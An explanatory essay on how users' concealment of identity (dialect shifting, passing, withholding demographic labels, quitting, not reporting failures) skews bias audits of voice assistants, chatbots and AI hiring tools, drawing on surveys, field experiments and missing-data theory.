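# User self-concealment and what it hides from bias audits of deployed models

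## What a bias audit reads, and what users can keep out of it

A bias audit compares how a system treats different groups of people. Auditors have studied hiring software, speech recognisers and chatbots, and many work from a deployment log, the stored record of inputs, outputs and user details from a system in real use. Concealment is any act by which a user hides an identity, or the behaviour that signals it, from a system. One reason people conceal is anticipated discrimination, the expectation of worse treatment because of one's group. If members of one group conceal more than others, the log will be missing more evidence about that group, and an auditor who compares the groups can get the wrong answer.

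For *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented American dialects. One speaker from the US Gulf Coast said of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, "I put on my white voice when I use it." The speaker did so when a quick response mattered. A respondent in Atlanta reported having "learned to adjust my dialect for voice recognition systems".

Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, a notice dated February 2026, says the company stores a transcript of each request, its category, whether Siri completed it, some details of the device and, if the user allows it, an approximate location. These are stored under a random identifier that changes several times an hour and isn't linked to the user's account. Apple keeps no audio unless the user opts in. An auditor reading the log of the Gulf Coast speaker's request would therefore see a transcript and a record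 that the request succeeded, but not the speaker's voice or race, or any sign that they have another way of talking. If the same person had tried their home dialect the day before and failed, the auditor could not connect the two attempts.

### Records of real use, and tests built by the auditor

Auditors have two sources of evidence, which the rule on automated hiring tools from New York City's consumer and worker protection department calls historical data and test data (NYC DCWP, 2023). Historical data come from past uses of the tool. Employers must generally use them but may use test data when there are too few historical data, according to the law firm Armstrong Teasdale's summary, *NYC Publishes Final Rule on Use of Automated Employment Decision Tools*.

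An audit's test data can be just a list of questions. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, audited Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, only by asking it questions. They took questions that Amazon had published, used a rule-based program to rewrite them in five other varieties of English, and varied the punctuation and typos, which gave 720 prompts. This is a form of paired test, in which the auditor sends the same request with only the identity signal changed. Leaving out the verb "to be", as is common in African American English and Singaporean English, led to many of the wrong answers. Rufus answered wrongly 6 times out of 108 when a question about a particular product contained the verb ("Is this jacket machine washable?"), and 25 times out of 36 when it did not.

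Users can't hide their dialect from a test like this, because none take part in it and the auditor chooses the dialect of every prompt. The absence of users also limits the result. Harvey and colleagues caution that prompts rewritten by software give evidence of bias against text in a dialect, but not yet against the people who speak it. They leave open how closely the rewritten questions match what real speakers type. If most speakers of African American English include the "is" that the rewritten prompts omit when they write to a shopping assistant, few of them ever experience that failure rate.

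Test results also go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a fairness audit of language models that sent 248,400 automated queries over thirteen months. In that time, providers retired two of the audited models, removed a third and changed a fourth without changing its name. The bias persisted in the successors, but in different forms. Regulators therefore have good reason to want records of real use as well, since only those show what happened to people.

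### What the record has to contain

For each person, a record-based audit needs a group label, an input and an outcome. The group label is the recorded value of the person's protected attribute. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the auditor has chosen to examine or on which the law restricts unequal treatment. The input is whatever the person gave the system, and the outcome is what the system returned.

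Bias audits are usually weakest in their demographic labels. According to Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, most institutions that run audits have incomplete demographic data because they never collected it, people declined to give it, or their records disagree. Without labels, an auditor cannot tell which group a system harmed. What users say matters separately from their labels. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots, found that what users brought to a conversation changed the replies more than who the users were. People can therefore change how the system treats them by changing what they say.

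Public chatbot logs lack much of the data a bias audit uses. *RAW* (2026) lists the fields in two logs that researchers often use, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and neither list includes a demographic label. Researchers can instead ask users for this information directly. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, paid users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan to donate their complete ChatGPT histories and fill in a demographic survey.

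| Log | Group label | Input | Outcome | Can an auditor follow one user? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, default settings | None listed | Transcript without audio | Success flag | For less than an hour |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | None listed | User's messages | Chatbot's replies | No |
| WildChat | None listed | User's messages | Chatbot's replies | Partly, by a scrambled internet address |
| Histories donated to Zaman and Garimella | Age bracket, gender and country, from a survey | User's messages | Chatbot's replies, which the researchers set aside | Yes |

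### Five forms of concealment

A user can remove or alter each of these items, most simply by withholding the label. Sifted, a news site, quoted Yvonne Jackson, a founder and AI product manager who took ethnicity off a LinkedIn profile and reported "an immediate lift" in reach. One person's impression proves little about LinkedIn, but the example shows how an auditor could be left with inputs and outcomes that they could not link to any group.

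Passing, which means being taken for a member of another group, is harder to spot because the label is still there. In late 2025, women on LinkedIn began changing their names or gender settings to male to see whether more people would see their posts. Hinchliffe (2025), in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, gathered some of their results. Lucy Ferguson became "Luke" for a day and counted 818% more impressions than over the previous week. Cass Cooper's visibility fell, which Cooper attributed to now registering as a Black man. LinkedIn denies that its ranking uses gender, race or age, and reasonably objects that before-and-after snapshots are unreliable. Whatever caused the changes, an auditor would have counted a woman's results as a man's during each experiment.

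The third form is to change the input. Examples include the "white voice" and the "non-Miami accent" that a Miami respondent told Liang and Wassink about using to place a call. Changing one's speech or writing to suit a listener or a machine is called accommodation. A similar practice, covering, is toning down the signs of an identity that others know or could know, as when an applicant leaves a women's chess club off a CV. People can only adjust signals they are aware of. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that language models respond differently to habits such as hedging ("maybe we could..."), which writers associated with one gender use more and which few people control deliberately. Signing off with a man's or a woman's name made only a marginal difference, so a woman who hides her name from a chatbot may hide very little of what it responds to.

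Some people exit instead, meaning they stop using a system or never start. For example, someone might give up on dictation and type the message by hand. About half of Liang and Wassink's respondents said they stop using the technology when it fails them. The log then gains no more labels, inputs or outcomes from them, and it has none from people who never started because a friend told them about the failures.

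The last form of self-concealment is to keep using the system and not report the harm. A Tucson respondent's first thought when a voice system failed was always "what am I doing wrong". People who blame themselves have little reason to press a feedback button, though this is an inference, because the survey did not count complaints. An audit can still detect the harm if the system records task success without user input, but it misses the harm if it relies on ratings and complaints.

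One act can be more than one form of concealment. If an auditor guesses race from a recording, a speaker who puts on a "white voice" has both changed the input and passed as white.

### Three gaps between groups

When users conceal information about themselves, "the gap between groups" can mean three things. The recorded gap is the difference an auditor computes from the log. The experienced gap is the difference in the outcomes users get, after any concealment. The natural-behaviour gap is the difference that would appear if nobody concealed anything.

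The natural-behaviour, experienced and recorded gaps can differ in size and even in direction. Suppose that Siri fails on the Gulf Coast speaker's home dialect but works when they use the "white voice". The natural-behaviour gap includes the failure that the speaker avoided, while the experienced gap leaves it out because the speaker got what they asked for. The recorded gap depends on labels that Apple's log lacks, and an auditor who guessed them might well count the success as a white speaker's.

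Which gap an audit should estimate depends on who is asking. A developer deciding whether a recogniser needs more dialect training wants the natural-behaviour gap, and a test like the one on Rufus comes closest to it, provided the test prompts resemble natural writing. Someone asking what treatment users actually received wants the experienced gap. However, comparing success rates misses the repetition, careful pronunciation and self-monitoring behind a successful request, which Liang and Wassink describe as "invisible labor". If one group has to make a constant effort to keep the experienced gap small, the groups are not being treated equally. People who have stopped using the system also no longer have outcomes to record. An auditor has to decide whether to count them as failures, and relying only on the log excludes them by default.

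### Three kinds of missingness

The statistical theory of missing data goes back to *Inference and Missing Data*, in which Rubin (1976) asked when an analyst can ignore the process that made data go missing and still draw correct conclusions. The answer depends on whether that process is related to the unrecorded values. Later writers sorted the possibilities into three kinds. In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) point out that the 1976 paper did not contain the phrase "missing completely at random", and that textbooks have since used "missing at random" in more than one sense.

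In a bias audit, the idea is easiest to see with a race question on a form. Here R indicates whether the answer is present, A is the person's race, and X is all the data the log holds for every person, including outcomes.

- **Missing completely at random:** P(R | X, A) = P(R). Whether the answer is missing is unrelated to anything about the person. A server fault that wipes the field from a random tenth of records is an example. The auditor loses precision and nothing else.
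- **Missing at random:** P(R | X, A) = P(R | X). Whether the answer is missing depends only on things that were recorded. Perhaps the question is easy to overlook on a phone, so phone users skip it more often, but among phone users the blanks have nothing to do with race. An auditor who knows each person's device can adjust for it.
- **Missing not at random:** race still matters after the auditor has taken X into account, either directly or through something unrecorded that goes with it. Black applicants might leave the box blank more often than white applicants with the same recorded details, because they expect the answer to count against them.

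Data that users conceal because they expect discrimination will usually be missing not at random (MNAR), unless the log records what drives that expectation. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook introduction, calls MNAR the most complex case and suggests either finding more data about why values are missing or running what-if analyses to see how much the result changes under different assumptions. More records of the same kind do not help, because they lack the same values.

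Tomar also tested whether hiding race and sex labels in US census survey data changed the fix an audit recommended for a biased model. The labels were hidden sometimes at random and sometimes mostly from groups outside the majority. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons, less often than when the complete audit was rerun with a different random seed, which changed it in 53.8%. But Tomar still used the true labels to measure the groups, and hiding a label in census data leaves the rest of the row unchanged. An auditor therefore can't use this result to estimate how wrong a gap computed from a log with real blanks might be.

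The theory also has an important limit here because it deals only with blanks in the record. Lucy Ferguson's day as "Luke" leaves a complete record with a false entry. When a speaker accommodates, the log shows no blank either, because it has no field for the sentence they would otherwise have said.

### Blanks with other causes

Some users hide information for privacy rather than out of fear, with no thought of how the system treats their group. Under Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, the company's employees may listen to a portion of the audio from users who opt in. One user may decline because they dislike the idea of strangers listening, and another because they expect the listener to judge their accent. Both accents are then missing from the log, and an auditor can't tell the two cases apart. The difference matters because a dislike of eavesdropping may be spread fairly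 evenly across groups, while the expectation of being judged probably is not.

In other cases, demographic information is missing because nobody asked users for it. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), a study of the stories people write with chatbots, notes that WildChat's users are anonymous and that their demographic make-up is unclear. An auditor who took that absence for concealment would be blaming users for a gap that comes from the dataset's design.

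An auditor who relies on a language model to guess users' gender could label many women as men, even if none of them had pretended to be men. Zaman and Garimella removed every message in which donors explicitly stated their age, gender or similar details, then had a language model guess those details from the remaining messages. The model misidentified half of the women as men, largely because it associated technical subjects with men.

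Most direct evidence of concealment comes from speech recognition and hiring. There is much less evidence for text chatbots, and some of it suggests that users readily disclose personal information. Of the 1.24 million messages that Zaman and Garimella collected, 34.5% contained such information. But their donors had agreed to share entire chat histories for money, so they were probably less guarded than most users. A person can also tell a chatbot about a job or an illness while concealing their race or religion.

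## Why people hide an identity, and what experiments show

Much of the vocabulary researchers use for selective disclosure comes from *Stigma* (1963), by the sociologist Erving Goffman. In his account, people whose stigma is visible or already known have to manage the awkwardness it causes in company, while those whose stigma is not visible have to manage information, deciding whom to tell, how much to tell, and when to lie. One way to do this is to pass, which means letting others assume they don't have the stigma. People who readily admit to a stigma can also cover, which means trying to keep it from dominating the encounter.

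The legal scholar Kenji Yoshino took up the idea of covering in a 2002 law review article and his 2006 book *Covering*. One of his examples is Franklin Roosevelt, who made sure he was seated behind a table before his Cabinet came in. The Cabinet knew that Roosevelt used a wheelchair, so he was covering rather than passing. Yoshino sorted covering into four kinds: people adjust their appearance, their cultural affiliations, how openly they campaign for their group, and whom they associate with.

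Yoshino mainly argued that American civil rights law protects people for what they are but often not for how they behave. In 1981 a federal court upheld an American Airlines ban on all-braided hairstyles against a challenge by Renee Rogers, a Black employee, partly because a hairstyle, unlike race, can be changed. A bias audit can also miss the burden of having to change one's behavior. If every Black employee had complied with the ban, the airline's disciplinary records could have looked identical across races, even though the ban burdened some employees more than others.

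### The psychology of a hidden stigma

The psychologist John Pachankis argued in *The Psychological Implications of Concealing a Stigma* (2007) that hiding a stigma brings its own burdens, even if it looks easier than having a visible one. A person who conceals must decide in each new setting whether to disclose, watch for signs that someone suspects, and do without the company of others who share the stigma, since they may be hiding too. Pachankis expected the strain to be worst when the stigma is on the person's mind, discovery is likely and the consequences would be serious. One response is to avoid such settings, which in an audit would count as exit.

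In *Living With a Concealable Stigmatized Identity* (2009), Quinn and Chaudoir surveyed people with identities they could hide, such as a history of mental illness. Respondents reported more psychological distress if they expected worse treatment when others found out, if the identity was more central to them, or if they thought about it more often. Slepian and Koch (2021) list the paper among several that link secrecy to lower well-being. These correlations don't establish the direction of cause, because distress may also lead people to expect worse treatment. But they do suggest that concealment does some harm even when it succeeds and no one discriminates.

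### What the self-concealment scale measures

In psychology, "self-concealment" means something narrower than concealment does in a bias audit. Larson and Chastain (1990), in *Self-Concealment*, defined it as "a predisposition to actively conceal from others personal information" that the person finds distressing or negative. Their scale has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), for a total between 10 and 50. Some statements describe a habit of keeping things to oneself, others having a painful secret or being afraid to tell. One reads, "If I shared all my secrets with my friends, they'd like me less."

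Larson and Chastain gave the scale to 306 people, mostly women working in human services, whose average score was about 26. Answers to the different items were consistent with each other (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is the maximum), and scores were fairly stable when 43 students retook the test four weeks later (a correlation of 0.81). Self-concealment had a correlation of only −0.27 with willingness to disclose, so it is more than a lack of openness, and some people who tell others a good deal still keep particular secrets.

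The scale has since become standard. Larson, Chastain and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Concealment*, reviewed 137 studies with more than 40,000 participants. High scorers tended to worry more about how others judged them (a correlation of 0.41) and to keep more secrets (0.35). But *Self-concealment predicts use of secrecy and attitude toward secrecy* reports that scores did not predict how capable people felt of keeping a secret.

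An auditor should not use this scale to estimate how many users hide from a biased judge. It measures a general habit of keeping distressing secrets, and its statements concern friends and other people in general, not employers or officials. A job applicant who is proud of an ethnic name and tells everyone they meet could score near the bottom of the scale, yet still take the name off a CV because they think a recruiter will hold it against them.

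### The decision to conceal

Whether someone hides an identity from a particular judge depends on what they expect to gain and lose. A simple rule sets out the comparison. Let *h* be the harm the person expects if the identity shows, *d* the chance that the judge detects the concealment, *f* the extra penalty for having hidden it, and *c* the cost of hiding. Showing the identity costs *h*. Hiding it costs *c* for certain and, with probability *d*, *h* + *f* as well. Someone who weighs only these things conceals when

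*h* > *c* + *d*(*h* + *f*).

The cost *c* has several parts. Hiding takes effort, as the theory of concealable stigma predicts. It can also reduce a person's sense of belonging. *Identity Uncertainty* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Dahis and colleagues, which found that Black American men who passed as white earned more but had weaker family ties. Hiding can also mean giving up credentials. An applicant who leaves the presidency of a Black students' society off a CV also leaves out evidence that they can lead.

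The rule uses the person's estimate of the judge's bias, in *h*, rather than the actual bias. People base that estimate on reputation, past experience and whatever the judge advertises.

### Whitened résumés

Hiding a minority identity is common where it is easy to do. Kudashvili and Lergetporer (2019), in *Do Minorities Misrepresent Their Ethnicity to Avoid Discrimination?*, collected several estimates. About 31% of immigrants to the United States in the early twentieth century Americanised their names, and 30% of Arab car dealers in Israel hid their names in advertisements. Of the American students interviewed, 31% of those who were Black and 40% of those who were Asian had concealed racial cues in their résumés.

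The student figures come from *Whitened Résumés* (2016), in which Kang, DeCelles and colleagues combined interviews, a laboratory task and a field experiment. Students described swapping a Chinese first name for an American one or leaving out work with ethnic organisations. One Black student omitted a prestigious scholarship because it would have revealed their race.

In the laboratory task, the researchers asked students from minority groups to write a résumé for a job advertisement. Some advertisements included a statement that the employer valued diversity, and others did not mention it. Students who read the diversity statement were about half as likely to whiten their résumés.

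Kang and colleagues then tested whether that trust was justified by sending invented résumés to 1,600 entry-level jobs in 16 American metropolitan areas. Résumés from Black applicants drew a callback 25% of the time when fully whitened and 10% when unchanged. For Asian applicants, the rates were 21% and 11.5%. Employers that advertised their commitment to diversity favoured whitened résumés just as much as other employers did. The diversity statements led applicants to expect less discrimination but did not reduce it, so applicants who believed them were more exposed to it.

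### The Georgian trust game

Kang and colleagues studied applicants and employers in separate experiments, while Kudashvili and Lergetporer observed both sides of the same transaction. They recruited 758 pupils aged 12 to 17 from six schools in Tbilisi, Georgia, where Armenians are a minority and first names reliably indicate ethnicity. Each pupil played a trust game with a partner from another school. One player, the trustor, received 10 tokens, worth about 80 US cents each in gift vouchers, and chose how many to send. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner, the trustee, decided how much to return.

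In two versions of the game, Georgian trustors saw a list of typical names and learned that the trustee's first name was on it. In another version, Armenian trustees chose whether the trustor would see a list of Armenian names, a list of Georgian names, or no message. The trustors knew the message came from the trustee, but their instructions did not list the trustee's options.

| What the Georgian trustor learned | Average tokens sent, out of 10 |
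|---|---|
| From the experimenters: the trustee has a Georgian name | 5.2 |
| From the experimenters: the trustee has an Armenian name | 4.0 |
| From an Armenian trustee: a false claim to a Georgian name | 5.19 |
| From an Armenian trustee: an Armenian name, or no message | 3.88 |
| Average over all Armenian trustees who had the choice | 4.44 |

Given the choice, 43% of the Armenian trustees claimed a Georgian name. None did so when the trustor was Armenian, so their motive was to avoid discrimination rather than a general wish to seem Georgian. Trustors sent those who claimed a Georgian name as much as they sent real Georgians, but still discriminated against the 56% who gave their real ethnicity. Across all Armenian trustees, the shortfall shrank from 1.2 tokens to about 0.8 by the raw averages, although Kudashvili and Lergetporer describe it as halved.

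Only one Armenian trustee chose to send no message. On average, the Armenian trustees expected to earn 3.1 tokens if they sent no message, the same as if they sent an Armenian name, so withholding a name seemed to offer no protection. If an audit had used the names they sent as labels, 43% of the labels would have been wrong and almost none missing.

The experiment also provides estimates of three gaps that an auditor might want to measure. The natural-behaviour gap was 1.2 tokens in favour of Georgians when Armenians could not conceal their identity. The experienced gap was about 0.8 when Armenians could choose their message. An auditor who sorted the trustees by the name they claimed would have recorded a gap of about 1.3, larger than either, because the Armenians who did best would have been counted as Georgians.

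The pupils' expectations also show that reluctance to hide an identity can outweigh the expected gain. Armenian trustees expected 5.34 tokens if they claimed a Georgian name and 3.12 if they gave an Armenian one, so *h* was about 2.2 tokens. The trustors believed every message, and lying carried no fee, so a trustee who cared only about tokens and expected to gain would always have lied. Yet 78% expected to gain and only 43% lied, so at least 35% of the trustees told the truth even though they expected to earn more by lying. Trustees were less likely to claim a Georgian name if they thought that speaking Armenian and having an Armenian name were important to being "truly Armenian". Pride in being Armenian made no difference, and trustees with a larger share of Armenian friends were more likely to lie.

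The classroom game made hiding unusually easy because the pupils never met and no one could check a name. A job applicant who hides their identity on a CV still has to attend the interview. The 43% figure therefore can't be applied to a hiring system, where detection is more likely but the stakes are also higher.

### Hiding a Pride flag

In *Sexual identity, gender, and anticipated discrimination in prosocial behavior*, Aksoy, Chadd and Koh (2023) tested whether people hide a sign of support for LGBTQ+ people when money depends on it. They recruited 282 Americans online, split almost evenly between lesbian women, gay men, heterosexual women and heterosexual men. Each chose an anonymous ID that included one of three striped flags, one of which resembled the rainbow Pride flag. Some chose before they knew what the ID was for. Others chose after learning that a stranger would see the ID before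 deciding how much of $5 to share with them.

Overall, the share choosing the Pride flag fell from 64% to 57% among participants who knew about the judge, a drop small enough to be chance. The share fell more sharply among women, from about 90% to 63% for lesbian women and from 56% to 33% for heterosexual women. Among men it rose by around 15 percentage points, though Aksoy and colleagues could not rule out chance for this increase. An auditor who looked only at the overall rate would have concluded that knowing about the judge made little difference.

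The 590 people who decided how to share the money gave an average of 38.8 out of 100 units to people who showed the Pride flag and 39.9 to people who showed another flag. The difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.6 units less for the Pride flag to 2.4 units more. Women who knew about the sharing game had expected people with the Pride flag to receive less.

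Aksoy and colleagues found some discrimination in an exploratory analysis. Socially conservative participants gave about 14 units less to people they took to be non-heterosexual than to people they took to be heterosexual. The result needs repeating, but if it holds, the women's caution was reasonable towards some of the people they might have met. The women had to choose one flag without knowing who would see it.

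The heterosexual women also dropped the flag, though they had no minority sexual identity to conceal. If an auditor used signs like this to guess who belongs to a group, the expectation of bias would lead some members and some non-members to drop the sign, and the auditor would not count them.

### Concealing caste from a co-worker

Chakraborty and colleagues studied the question over a day's work instead of a brief online encounter. They hired young men for data entry in rural Uttar Pradesh, in northern India, and formed 532 pairs, each with one man from the General Castes (upper castes) and one from the Scheduled Castes, which have long faced exclusion and "untouchability". All the men had surnames that identify caste. The researchers randomly assigned each pair to be introduced by full names, by first names only, or by first names with an instruction not to reveal their caste.

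Hiding caste made relations between the two men worse, which suggests that knowing a partner's caste does more than enable discrimination. In a trust game at the end of the day, men introduced by full names sent their partner 27 of 50 rupees, while men in both other conditions sent about 23. Men in those two conditions also felt less close to their partners and less able to show their "true selves", and they rated both their own work and their partner's lower, though overall output did not change. Trust and closeness were lower in both caste groups. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that where caste shapes so much of daily life, people are more at ease when they know whom they are dealing with. The uncertainty created by concealment therefore harms the other person too.

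Hiding caste also did not remove a disparity in who took the senior role. For most tasks, each pair chose one man as senior partner, who operated the tablet and earned a 50-rupee bonus. When both men knew each other's caste, the upper-caste man took that role 60% of the time, although the two groups had scored similarly on reading and typing tests. The share did not change when names were withheld. Upper-caste men rated their own typing higher than their test results justified, which Chakraborty and colleagues think may explain the disparity. However, partners still worked out the caste of about three quarters of the men told to hide it, using clues such as speech and where the men lived, so the experiment was not a clean test of what happens when caste is unknown.

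Scheduled Caste men had more to fear from disclosure, but they did not hide their caste more often than upper-caste men when they were free to choose. In the pairs introduced by first names only, 42% of workers said that their partner had told them his caste, and the rate was similar for both groups. Disclosure was usually mutual, and across the two conditions without surnames, both men told in 86 pairs, neither told in 231, and only one told in 24. When the researchers asked the men to keep their caste secret, upper-caste men guessed their partner's caste correctly about 67% of the time, compared with about 82% for Scheduled Caste men. Scheduled Caste men were evidently better at hiding their caste than upper-caste men were.

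An auditor could therefore be wrong to assume that the disadvantaged group always conceals more. In this setting, whether a man revealed his caste depended heavily on whether his partner did, and a log of individual records would not include the partner's choice.

### Expected bias and actual bias

The judges in these experiments were people, so separate evidence is needed on how users behave towards automated systems. With human judges, people concealed their identity according to the bias they expected, which was sometimes far from the bias they faced. Students whitened their résumés less for some employers that discriminated as much as the rest. Women hid a flag that barely disadvantaged its bearers on average. Aksoy and colleagues point to two earlier experiments, by Alston and by Charness and colleagues, in which women hid their gender from employers who did not penalise it. Armenian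 pupils were right to expect discrimination but overestimated it, expecting a penalty of 2.2 tokens for giving an Armenian name when the actual penalty was 1.3.

People can conceal more from a less biased system than from a more biased one, so an auditor can't use the amount of hiding to measure bias. Two groups that expect the same harm will also conceal at different rates if one gives up more by hiding.

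Résumé whitening can also distort a comparison between employers. Suppose two companies both call back 25% of Black applicants with whitened résumés and 10% of those without, as in the experiment by Kang and colleagues. One company advertises its commitment to diversity, and 30% of its Black applicants whiten their résumés. The other doesn't, and 60% of its Black applicants do. An auditor who learned the applicants' race from a separate form would find that the first company called back 14.5% of its Black applicants and the second 19%. If both called back white applicants at the same rate, the company that advertised diversity would have the larger recorded racial gap in callbacks, although both companies treat any given résumé identically.

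## How people change their behaviour for automated systems

The best evidence on how people change their behaviour for automated systems comes from speech recognition, where users usually notice errors at once. *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2020 test by Koenecke and colleagues, in which recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft had word error rates up to twice as high for African American speakers as for white speakers. People who encounter errors that often have a practical reason to speak differently, whatever they think of the company.

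### What speakers do when recognition fails

Liang and Wassink recruited 494 people between July 2023 and August 2025 through word of mouth, flyers and online ads. They kept the 215 who spoke one of the target dialects and had answered nearly all the questions. Respondents, who included the Gulf Coast speaker with the "white voice", ticked every strategy they used when a system failed to understand them.

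| Site | People | Where the team recruited | Repeated themselves | Imitated the voice assistant | Asked someone else to operate it | Stopped using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | Community centres and a conference of Black engineers | 87.2% | 16.3% | 10.5% | 47.7% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | Word of mouth | 75.4% | 26.2% | 21.3% | 36.1% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | Students and staff of one university | 83.7% | 46.5% | 37.2% | 55.8% |
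| Tucson | 25 | A Yaqui cultural centre and a Native American student centre | 84.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 80.0% |
| All sites | 215 | | 82.8% | 26.5% | 21.9% | 49.8% |

In Atlanta, 58.1% also said they changed the way they spoke or code-switched (moved from one dialect or language to another). The team surveyed Atlanta first and then replaced that option with more specific ones. Of the 129 people at the other three sites, 72.9% spoke louder, 71.3% slowed down, 66.7% enunciated more and 59.7% changed their words. The survey therefore gives no separate figure for how many people hid a dialect, because the Atlanta option covers any change of speech and the later questionnaires did not ask about code-switching.

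The figure for stopping is also hard to interpret. Liang and Wassink take it to mean quitting completely, but the option read "I just stop using it" and everyone in the sample reported using voice technology regularly. Some respondents probably meant that they gave up on a task or a device. The survey could also undercount people who quit, because anyone who had abandoned voice technology altogether would not have qualified as a regular user. Liang and Wassink cite Pospisil and colleagues, who found that about 76% of people who consider the effort and worry excessive never go back to voice assistants.

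These answers are all self-reports from people who chose to take part, so the percentages can't be generalised to all speakers of these dialects. The 80% in Tucson is 20 people. The survey also had no comparison group of mainstream American English speakers. Almost anyone will repeat a command that a smart speaker has misheard, so an auditor would need to know how much more often people who speak these dialects have to do it.

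The sites did differ in how people explained the failures. African American and Native American respondents were the most aware of having to code-switch. Gulf Coast respondents blamed themselves the most and were the most likely to accept the failures and carry on, which fits their low rate of stopping. If that pattern is general, people who keep using a system, and so remain in its logs, may differ from those who stop both in how often it fails them and in whom they blame.

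Many people who adjust their speech for a product would still let researchers hear their usual speech. Of the respondents, 75.5% said they would give voice samples to improve recognition, and another 17.9% said they might. Some wanted payment, including an Atlanta respondent who felt "embarrassed, sad, and defeated" after recognition failures.

### Clearer speech and a different dialect

Mengesha and colleagues had earlier followed 30 African American users for two weeks. The participants kept video diaries of their attempts to dictate messages, set reminders and make calls, and 28 of them (93%) reported changing how they spoke to get better results. The researchers had screened 1,865 people and chosen only users who already believed that errors happened because of the way they talked. People who believe this have a reason to adapt, so the 93% figure can't serve as an estimate for African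 American users in general.

Even in this group, only 15 of 28 people agreed that they had to modify their speech because the technology does not understand people from their racial group, while 4 were neutral and 9 disagreed. An auditor who counted every adjustment as a response to anticipated discrimination would therefore overcount.

Some adjustments do not hide a dialect. One participant avoided slang and spoke "real clear". Mengesha and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which speakers lengthened their vowels after a recogniser made an error, which is not a feature of any regional dialect. Mengesha and colleagues leave open whether African American users drop features of their dialect for a machine or mostly just speak more carefully. The difference is large for an auditor with recordings, who can still hear African American English in slow, careful speech but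 not in a convincing "white voice".

Some users don't adapt. Two of the 30 diarists reported no change, and about 42% of the Atlanta respondents did not tick the option for changing their speech. They may have refused on principle, or the system may have understood them well enough, but neither study distinguishes between these explanations.

### Adapting before the first failure

Some people change their speech before a machine has misheard them. Harrington and colleagues (2022), in *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, asked 30 Black adults aged 50 or over, from lower-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit, to put health questions to a Google Home smart speaker. More than half had never used a stand-alone voice assistant, but some assumed from the start that they would have to speak something closer to Standard English, and they took their time over their first questions. One participant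 compared this to the code-switching that Black Americans do with other people "all the time". Harrington and colleagues argue that decades of code-switching had taught participants to expect the same demand from a device.

Other participants adapted only after something went wrong. They reworded questions, spoke more distinctly, or dropped a question and asked about something else. The researchers found these moments by comparing session recordings with the queries that Google had saved. One participant asked for information on preventing diabetes, but the device interrupted and saved only "I'm a borderline diabetic, is there any information". It then gave general facts about glucose intolerance. An auditor who had only the saved text would see a plausible question followed by a relevant answer.

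Dialect did not cause all of the trouble. All but two participants had difficulty with the phrase that wakes the device, which other researchers have also found among older adults in general. Harrington and colleagues think cultural background explains many of the breakdowns better than age does, but they had no comparison group of older white users, so they can't tell how much each contributed.

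### Applicants who expect an AI assessor

Researchers can measure the change directly in hiring by telling similar applicants different things about who will assess them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) did this in 12 studies with 13,342 participants, reported in *AI assessment changes human behavior*. People who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human.

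One of the experiments included a group that nobody would assess, to approximate how people normally describe themselves. On a seven-point scale of how analytically they approach tasks, this group averaged 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. Participants adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. If an employer had accepted only candidates who scored above 6, 27% of participants would have qualified under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

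The effect also appeared when something was at stake, though it was small. Goergen and colleagues asked people to rank eight of their own attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, and offered places in a research pool to those who did well. People who expected an algorithm to judge the ranking placed the analytical attributes slightly higher. On Upwork, a freelancing site, applicants for an event-planning job rated themselves 4.41 out of 7 for being analytical when told in the advertisement that an AI would assess them, and 4.02 when told a human would. The Upwork comparison is weaker because the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment.

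Participants changed their answers because of what they believed an AI would reward. When Goergen and colleagues asked people to consider that the algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected, their rankings looked like those of people assessed by a human. Applicants who were told that an AI would handle the early stages and a human would decide gave rankings between those for an AI and those for a human.

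This complicates audits of hiring software. Goergen and colleagues note that laws in New York City, Illinois and the European Union now require organisations to disclose when they use AI to assess people. Two employers with identical software could still collect different answers because they worded this notice differently, as with the diversity statements in job advertisements. The adjustment may also vary between groups. In a sample chosen to match the US population, age was the only characteristic that clearly altered the effect, and the effect faded among people over about 62. An auditor comparing age groups might therefore be comparing younger applicants who had adjusted their answers with older applicants who mostly had not.

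Job seekers describe more deliberate tactics. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) drew on applicant interviews and Reddit comments to study automated video interviews. Nine interviewees and 41 Reddit comments described using certain keywords on purpose. One commenter, in the researchers' paraphrase, called it "less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases". Others had a language model write their answers, and some used an AI voice to deliver them. People who post about beating these interviews are unlikely to be typical applicants, so the counts don't indicate how common the tactics are.

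An AI voice can remove an applicant's accent from the record, whether or not the applicant wants that. In *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) tested two speech-generation and voice-cloning services, Speechify and ElevenLabs, and found that quality differed across five English accents. If a clone reproduces an applicant's accent badly, an auditor who guesses group membership from the recording is judging the software's accent instead of the applicant's.

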